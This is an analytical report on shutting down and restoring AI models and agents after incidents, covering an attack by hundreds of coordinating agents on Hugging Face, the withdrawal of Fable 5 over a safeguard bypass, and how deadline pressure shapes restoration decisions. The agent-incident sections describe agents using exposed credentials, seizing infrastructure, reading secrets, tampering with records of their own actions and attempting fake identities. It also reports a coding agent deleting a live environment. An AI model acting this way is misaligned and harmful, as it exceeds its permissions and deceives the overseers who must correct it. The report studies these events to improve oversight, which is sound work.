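On the afternoon of 8 July, agents started leaving each other messages again. Over the next few days, they found credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and used some of them to get into Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

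METR also disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents that broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A repair that only protected the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive. In about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, METR also found that agents had tampered on a small scale with the records of their own actions.

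At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, apparently by accident. They included all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know why. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued for another day. The remaining agents still had the credentials and tools that the others had shared, and they collected more credentials and copied source code.

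OpenAI chose nearly the best sessions it could have ended, but the attack continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems.

OpenAI kept running its tests because it didn't know that its agents were responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

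### The shutdown of 19 to 29 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving accounts on the package service. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. As on 27 June, they had a security alert and a test that seemed to be causing it, but this time they didn't wait for a full explanation.

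Even so, five and a half hours passed between the alert and when the first runs were stopped. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. If responders had paused the runs within half an hour of the alert, as they are expected to under OpenAI's later rule, they would have done so about two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

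On the same day, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain full control of the service. Stopping only the research model would therefore have been too narrow. Stopping only ExploitGym would have been too narrow as well, since the first message board had grown out of ordinary training tasks. OpenAI widened the shutdown over the following ten days:

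| Date | What OpenAI stopped or closed |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages, 22 accounts that agents had created, and outgoing network access for the sandboxed workloads |
| By 23 July | All reported workloads using the research model's family, and access to the weights |
| 25 July | All training and inference with the research model and models derived from it |
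| 29 July | One more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family |

OpenAI also blocked the sandboxes' access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment. Closing the network was the most dependable of these measures because it didn't require knowing which agents or models were involved, which OpenAI was still working out on 20 July. By then, it had found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced.

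Shutting down a model, by contrast, requires a complete list of its copies and versions. OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found one last checkpoint still in use. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may explain why nobody noticed it, but doesn't say what the checkpoint had been doing. If it was running behind the closed network, the oversight was much less dangerous than it would have been a week earlier. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. The announcement may have been accurate, since the missed checkpoint was another member of the family, but few readers would have guessed from it that any member was still in use.

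GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, remained available to the public. METR attributes about 5% of the agents in the attack to it. OpenAI had run the tests without the safeguards it applies to its products. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they support treating the public version differently from the one in the tests. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from all customers would not have closed any route out of the research environment. OpenAI later restored the research workloads one at a time.

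### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They reviewed the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' recorded reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers. OpenAI didn't pay for the review, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

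OpenAI set the investigation's scope at 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the summary by Redwood's investigator, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the team could see. The investigators reviewed only one transcript from before the repair. They couldn't run the research model themselves and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems directly.

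OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the investigators were sometimes slow to notice, and METR can't rule out that the agents' analysis was misleading. The broad findings are still fairly convincing, because the investigators could check many of them against the messages. The count of coordinators and the explanation of their motives depend more on the model's judgement.

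The review's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repair plans. The review provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved after the restart, but because of this scope it did not assess whether OpenAI was right to let the run continue on 27 June or to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of such incidents when it published its report in August.

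## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every user

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all its customers, although no agent had misbehaved. The US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block any that might help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

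### From a phone call to a global shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described much less warning, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details.

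Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still available when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., the time given in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Many customers could keep working, with some loss of capability, because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

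Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and understood the real worry to be the bypass.

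### Sorting users by nationality

To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to know whether each request came from a foreign person. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A network address suggests where someone is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither distinguishes an American working in Paris from a French colleague.

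Even a passport wouldn't always have shown whether a user counted as a foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules exclude lawful US residents from that category, so Anthropic would have needed immigration records as well. When a company builds a product on Anthropic's API, the API key identifies the company, not the people using the product. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The order was already in force, so cutting everyone off was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

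Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy. The government restricted access by nationality because it was using export law, which regulates what reaches foreigners. Applying that law to remote use of a model was itself a stretch. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently held that remote access to cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred.

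The missing nationality check only partly explains the shutdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to come offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have kept serving Americans under the letter's terms, but the government would probably have looked for another way to get the models withdrawn.

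According to reports collected in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the government also turned down a request from Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, to exempt British nationals and companies, which would have been a simpler way to divide users. An official called the idea of exempting any one country "completely illogical". Being able to divide users helps only if whoever gives the order accepts the division.

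### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that this did not justify recalling a commercial product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new model releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

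Anthropic's later tests supported its objection. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts called for a reversal.

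These comparisons are good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have. They are weaker evidence about harder targets, because the demonstration used flaws that less capable models could also find. Anthropic answers that it designed its classifiers with a safety margin, blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so a bypass can unblock some of those requests without unblocking anything dangerous. Anthropic put this bypass in that category.

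A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The criticism has some merit, because a bypass that only gets into the margin is like a near miss and justifies an urgent investigation, and perhaps a pause for the affected model.

The reason for withdrawing Mythos 5 as well is less clear. Mowshowitz argues that leaving it available would at least have let the Glasswing work continue. He is right as far as the bypass is concerned, because organisations that already had Mythos 5, the less protected model, gained nothing from a way round Fable 5's safeguards. But Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence could apply to either model.

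### Who got access back, and when

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, and Reuters reported near-daily meetings with officials from the start. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. However, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic made more, and access came back in steps:

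- On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees regained access too, as did Anthropic's own.
- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products. Anthropic said that the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

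Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense because the government could name everyone who would get it. By then, Lutnick had switched from dividing its users by nationality to dividing them by organisation, so a French engineer at a listed company could use it while an American at an unlisted one could not. The switch was practical because Anthropic had only ever released Mythos 5 to named partners. Fable 5 had no such list, so its users waited for a decision that covered all of them.

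Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to bring back the remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners.

*The Law of Stop* describes this return as sequenced and conditioned on evidence, and says current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of return. The description is fair, but the conditions were hard to see in advance. On 12 June an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not meet by repairing anything. Two weeks later, the decision seemed to depend on how well the new safeguards worked and whether Anthropic would cooperate on future releases. If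 the government had set out its conditions in the first letter, Anthropic might have needed fewer attempts to meet them.

Stopping the models also took far fewer people than restarting them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the June controls had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The heads of various agencies approved the return one after another. It is reasonable to make a dangerous system easier to stop than to restart, but this makes a mistaken stop more harmful. During this stop, defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. The security researcher Alex Stamos, whom Mowshowitz quotes from The Verge, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and deploying open-weight models.

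### What the new classifier cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to block the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

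An attacker can try more than once, though. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The figure also applies to only one technique, and attackers may find another. Anthropic has therefore invited outside researchers to submit new bypasses for review.

CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong too, the test supports restoring Fable 5 but makes the original shutdown harder to justify.

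The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure, but when attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block many more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 99% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 100 for every attack. Those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the harm per request is modest, but programmers who had chosen Fable 5 for its ability would notice the difference.

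Anthropic later narrowed its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that biology questions were switched to a weaker model about 85% less often after an update to a separate set of classifiers. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said its cybersecurity safeguards were blocking 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the model was now allowed to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic's decision to allow it supports the company's view that the researchers' finding was minor, although the government had also had the summer to strengthen its defences.

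### How a bypass differs from an agent incident

In this case, people got a model to do something its developer had tried to prevent. No agent had exceeded its instructions, and nobody had shown any harm. Withdrawing the model stopped the problem more completely than it would after an agent incident, because the bypass worked only while Fable 5 was answering and left no stray scripts or copied credentials to find. But other public models could do the same work, so the withdrawal probably removed little of the danger the report described.

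The difference matters even more when deciding who gets access back. Exploiting a bypass takes somebody who wants to misuse the model, so restoring it only to vetted organisations lowers the risk even if the bypass still works. But an agent can delete a database even when its user means no harm, as happened to Lemkin. The 200-person firm would therefore gain much less from a list of trusted employees than Lutnick gained from his list of trusted organisations.

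### Building the divisions in advance

Administrators can restore access selectively only along lines that their systems can already enforce. The June case involved five such lines, and only some of them were usable:

| Division | What has to exist first | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A verified record of each user | Anthropic could not check nationality |
| Organisation | Accounts tied to named organisations | Listed organisations got Mythos 5 back first |
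| Region | A reliable check of location | Location could not settle who was covered, because the order included foreign persons inside the United States |
| Task | A classifier that recognises risky requests | Fable 5 returned, with blocked requests going to Opus 4.8 |
| Tool or product | A separate switch for each | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own products before the cloud platforms |

A provider with no way to separate its users can build one while the system is off, but everyone has to wait for it. Anthropic could have started checking users' documents in June, but it has so many users that the government might well have lifted the order before the checks were finished. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. This may be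 simple for a company with a few hundred known employees, but a public service would have to collect sensitive documents from millions of people in case such an order came again.

The manager's request to restore the agent for one team assumes that the 200-person firm can control access by team. If all 200 people share one key to the agent, the administrators can only turn it on for everyone or leave it off. Giving each team its own credential takes little work on an ordinary day, but during an incident somebody would have to create the credentials, decide what each should give access to, and test them while the manager waits.

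If the vendor can suspend only whole companies, all 200 people at the firm could lose access because of one employee's violation. Before signing a contract, the firm should ask whether the vendor can suspend a single account, and whom to call if it suspends too many.

Too many divisions are hard to maintain. Five teams, four tools and a choice between reading and writing make 40 combinations, and the records go out of date whenever someone changes teams. The firm should start with the divisions that match its most likely faults, such as separating write access to the shared system from access to a team's own code. During a stand-down drill, the organisers can switch the agent off for one team, then check that the team has lost access and that the others can still work.

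## How pressure changes the decision

Once each team at the 200-person firm has its own credential, the administrators can give the deadline team its agent back by changing one setting, so they can no longer tell that team's manager that the system doesn't allow it. They have to defend a judgement about an untested repair to someone who has a real deadline and may outrank them.

Production pressure usually changes which downsides people notice and what they think they have to prove. People are seldom ordered to ignore safety. Pressure is also easy to blame in hindsight. Nearly every organisation has deadlines, so a deadline close to a bad decision is weak evidence that the deadline caused it. If somebody reversed a recommendation without any new data, that is much stronger evidence, but few cases are that clear.

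### The cost that people can see

People can measure what they lose while an agent is off. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the breaches that the new controls prevented, because those never happened.

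Keeping an agent off can be the right decision and still look wrong afterwards. In the earlier invented example, restoring the agent for everyone for a day had an 11% chance of damaging the shared system. Keeping it off was right because the damage would have cost $2 million. But in the other 89% of cases, the firm would have lost a day's work with the agent without preventing any damage. An administrator who restores the agent too early in five separate incidents with the same odds has about a 56% chance (0.89⁵) of causing no damage, and by then colleagues may think a more cautious administrator has poor judgement.

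Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how pressure can push an organisation towards accidents. In his model, an organisation has to stay within three limits: it must not run out of money, overload its staff or cause accidents. Managers see the financial limit in every budget and staff feel the workload limit every day, so both keep moving away from those limits and towards the accident limit, which is hard to see until they cross it. The model doesn't predict how fast any organisation will drift, but it explains how a firm can take more and more risk without anyone deciding to.

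Just after a public incident, the harm is as visible as the downtime, so caution is easier to defend. After its two-week pause, OpenAI accepted a measurable delay by holding back a large training run until 28 August while it set higher standards for the training environment. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited longer without competitors. OpenAI restarted much faster on 7 July, after an incident that only insiders knew about, but without OpenAI's reasons, the contrast isn't evidence that pressure decided that restart.

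### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints, and they wanted to wait until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers disputed the data. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, then recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

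Thiokol staff later told the presidential commission that they normally had to show a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it wasn't. They couldn't, because they had very little data from cold launches. Their recommendation changed within hours even though nobody had produced new data, which is unusually direct evidence of pressure changing a decision.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the simplest version of this story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. For years, O-rings had come back damaged from successful flights, and engineers and managers had come to regard the damage as acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, production pressure mattered mostly before that evening, by shaping what everyone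 thought was normal. If she is right, honest managers who follow the rules aren't enough protection.

The 200-person firm has the same problem with its evidence. Its administrators have a theory of the cause and an untested fix, so they can't show either that the agent is safe or that it will delete anything again. With evidence this weak, the decision depends almost entirely on who has to provide the proof. The agent stays off if the manager has to prove that it is safe, but the team gets it back if the administrators have to prove that it is dangerous.

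Anthropic has had to act without clear evidence under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks from its models. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the policy's latest revision. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it might still not have applied those safeguards by then.

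An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability or stricter safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide the required safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

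Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described RAND's highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a company that paused alone would fall behind, and less careful developers might take the lead.

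Karnofsky also described how the old commitment affected Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to declare that safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he had little to gain by admitting it, but weaker evidence that the calls were sound, because he was part of the process.

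The change to the policy itself is a clearer case of outside pressure changing a rule, because Anthropic's stated reasons include what its competitors and the government were or weren't doing. That doesn't mean the change was wrong. Williams and Freund worried that it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of the limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

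The policy concerned new models, not agents returning after an incident. Anthropic did pause some tests and training after its own incidents that summer, but it said in August that a pause would not be required for its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A coming share sale is an obvious source of pressure, but it can't fully explain the decisions, because the two companies chose differently.

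### How exceptions accumulate

NASA's treatment of falling foam shows how a first exception can turn into routine. Pieces of insulating foam sometimes broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and struck the spacecraft. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers handled these strikes over a decade:

| Flight | What NASA did about the debris |
|---|---|
| January 1992 | It launched the next shuttle before closing its investigation of the foam loss, for the first time |
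| June 1992 | It listed the foam loss as an "accepted risk" |
| April 1993 | It described the damage as "within experience base" |
| November 1997 | It tested repairs over nine flights, found the fix ineffective and eventually closed the matter as an accepted risk |
| October 2002 | It didn't open a formal anomaly, although foam had gouged a booster |

After the October 2002 strike, NASA assigned an engineering analysis that wasn't due until after the next flight. At that flight's readiness review, a manager argued that the shuttle had flown 112 times without serious foam damage, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the design hadn't changed. The board found that the design had changed and that the other two points were very weak reasons to fly.

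NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. The board later put the real rate of foam loss at about one mission in ten. The chance of at least one foam loss over the next two flights was therefore about 19%, rather than the 2% implied by the safety office's estimate. The second of those flights was Columbia's, which launched on 16 January 2003. Foam struck the shuttle's wing during the launch, and it broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

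By the time of the October 2002 strike, NASA also had a deadline. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that NASA had agreed with Congress in 2001 to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and that several employees complained to the board about pressure to meet that date. The board called the deadline "artificial" and wrote, in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), that NASA was effectively on probation with the White House and Congress. It was more careful about the foam decision, writing only that the need to keep the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the managers. That inference is reasonable because delaying the next flight would have put the date at risk, but the evidence is weaker than for Challenger.

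"It has worked fine so far" is as weak an argument for an agent as it was for the shuttle's foam strikes, and the claim that nothing has changed may be just as wrong if a vendor updated the model overnight. But administrators have less excuse for taking the risk, because they can stop an agent again, restore it with fewer rights or test it on a copy, while a shuttle can't return to the pad after launch. They may also drift into accepting the risk faster, since 200 people can run more sessions in a morning than the shuttle made flights in two decades.

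At the firm, the first exception may be sound, because the deadline user's work is worth much more than the expected loss of about $1,600. An ordinary user would gain only $400 from a day with the agent at the same expected loss. But the next person to ask probably won't mention this calculation, only that somebody else has the agent and nothing went wrong, although one day without an incident is almost no evidence that the repair worked. A director may not need an argument, because refusing a director can be riskier for an administrator than refusing anyone else. If that happens a few times, the agent goes to the people with the most influence instead of those who need it most.

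### A usage target at Amazon

In December 2025, a customer-facing system in Amazon's cloud business was interrupted after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", The Decoder reports. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon agent.

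Amazon rejected this account. It blamed a user who had misconfigured an access role, said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and called the claim about a second event entirely false. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

The two accounts of the December event are partly compatible, because a person can give an agent excessive rights and the agent can then choose a destructive way to use them. Gizmodo similarly accepts that a person could have made the same error but notes that in this case an agent did. Amazon responded with safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This is sensible whichever account is right, and it suggests that a second person's approval had not always been required.

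Unnamed sources also said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had encouraged staff to use Kiro instead of the outside tools that some engineers would have preferred. These reports are evidence of pressure to use the company's agents, but they don't connect the target to the engineers' decision in December. A developer could also meet a weekly target by asking AI to explain some code, without giving an agent access to a live system.

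A target like this could do more harm after a shutdown. If the 200-person firm had one and turned its agent off for a week, usage would fall to zero. Every manager judged on usage would then have a reason to ask for the agent back, even if their team didn't need it. The firm can remove that incentive by not counting shutdown weeks.

### Substitutes and impostors

OpenAI warns that people who lose an approved agent may switch to one that nobody monitors. There are no figures for how many do so after a shutdown, and managers can use this risk to argue for restoring any agent, however dangerous. The firm can measure traffic from its network to other AI services before and after the shutdown. If the traffic rises sharply, a read-only version of the agent may bring some people back without giving anyone write access.

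The person asking may also be an impostor. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI have warned about Scattered Spider, a criminal group whose members pose as employees and persuade help-desk staff to reset those employees' passwords and move the second step of the login to a device the group controls. In April 2024 the US health department warned hospitals about callers who gave stolen identity details and claimed they couldn't receive a login code because their phone was broken. It recommended calling the employee back on the number on record.

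The same trick could work after an agent incident. Everyone knows the agent is off, so an urgent request for its return is plausible, and an impostor could use nearly the same words as the deadline team's manager. A successful impostor would get more than a password, because the agent can search the firm's systems and act on them without much help.

An agent that the shutdown missed could in principle send such a request itself. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Those actions fall well short of impersonating a colleague to get switched back on, and for most firms a human impostor is the greater risk. Calling the requester back on a known number takes a minute or two and guards against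 both.

### When the demand is right

A request to restore an agent can be reasonable even when it comes with pressure. A hospital that uses the agent to schedule operations may have patients waiting, and a security team that loses its agent during an attack may be unable to keep up. In these cases the shutdown can harm other people, and administrators who treat every request as an attempt to weaken safety will sometimes cause that harm.

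Security workers have a good case for fewer restrictions. In April 2026 OpenAI released a less restricted model for cybersecurity work, after some of its partners complained that earlier models refused questions useful to both attackers and defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that access was initially limited to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and would be widened later. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

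OpenAI did something similar in August, when it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model, days after delaying Astra because of that model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

The demand probably did influence decisions about access here, and the result looks reasonable. People OpenAI could identify made a specific complaint, and it gave them more access without giving it to everyone or releasing Astra. But neither case involved restoring an agent that had caused damage, and vetting users wouldn't repair such an agent.

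Vetting can also fail the people it is meant to serve. In August 2026, members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reported losing their access. One wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that they had used the access without trouble for more than a month. OpenAI's support staff reportedly confirmed a technical fault and told the user to apply again. The new check found the user ineligible, and staff said they could neither change that result nor restore the old approval. Two others described similar problems.

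SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access. OpenAI blamed an error on its side, and the forum posts fit that explanation. There is good evidence that people lost access, but no evidence that OpenAI intended it. It was easy to assume that OpenAI was deliberately removing defenders' access because the news came in the same week as its announcement about pausing training.

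It is harder to say whether the second check was wrong, because it may have rejected a legitimate researcher or the first check may have approved someone it shouldn't have. A firm that asks everyone to reapply after a shutdown could create the same confusion. The firm should keep a list of who had which access before the incident, and name someone who can compare an old approval with a new refusal. That person would need to verify the applicant separately, since an impostor would also claim to have had access before.

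### Preparing for the pressure

The firm's simplest protection is to write its restoration criteria before an incident, when nobody has a deadline at stake. The manager can then ask for an exception, but can't easily argue about what the standard should have been. The criteria should also say what counts as an incident. NASA had a formal process for anomalies, but it classified the October 2002 foam loss as a lesser "action", so its rules didn't require anyone to discuss the loss before Columbia's launch. At the firm, any unapproved change to the shared system could automatically count as an incident, however small the damage.

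Written criteria offer little protection if people can rewrite them under pressure. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Both views are reasonable for a policy meant to last for years, but a firm needs more stable criteria during an incident. It could let people change the criteria at any time but apply the changes only from the next incident onward.

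The criteria also have to be achievable. Karnofsky concluded from Anthropic's experience that ambitious but achievable targets push people to improve safeguards, while impossible ones distort their judgement about risk. If the firm demanded 6,000 session-hours without damage, a pilot with one user would take 750 working days, and somebody would find a reason to call the incident minor long before it ended.

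The person who decides should not belong to the team that wants the agent back. This helps only if that person can resist the same pressure. NASA's headquarters safety office was separate from the shuttle programme, yet it produced the misleading 99% estimate. An outsider such as a security chief may also be too cautious, because they don't have to meet the team's deadline. The manager should therefore estimate how much harm the delay will do, and the administrators should estimate the risk separately. The decider then weighs two figures that neither side has adjusted to suit its case.

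Exceptions should expire automatically, so that access granted for one afternoon doesn't become permanent. The administrators can give the deadline team a credential that stops working at six o'clock, and anyone who wants another day has to ask again. Expiry can interrupt an agent halfway through a change, so the harness should stop accepting new tasks some time before the credential expires, and the administrators should check for queued work afterwards.

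Each exception also needs a written record, made before access returns. For the deadline team, it might read:

- **Request:** the team's manager, confirmed by a call to the number on record
- **Access:** one user and one agent, with a credential for the team's own code only
- **Reason:** a customer deadline today, worth about $8,000
- **Known risk:** nobody has tested the repair, and a surviving fault could damage the team's code
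- **Expiry:** six o'clock today, with no automatic renewal
- **Decision:** the head of security, who doesn't report to the team's manager

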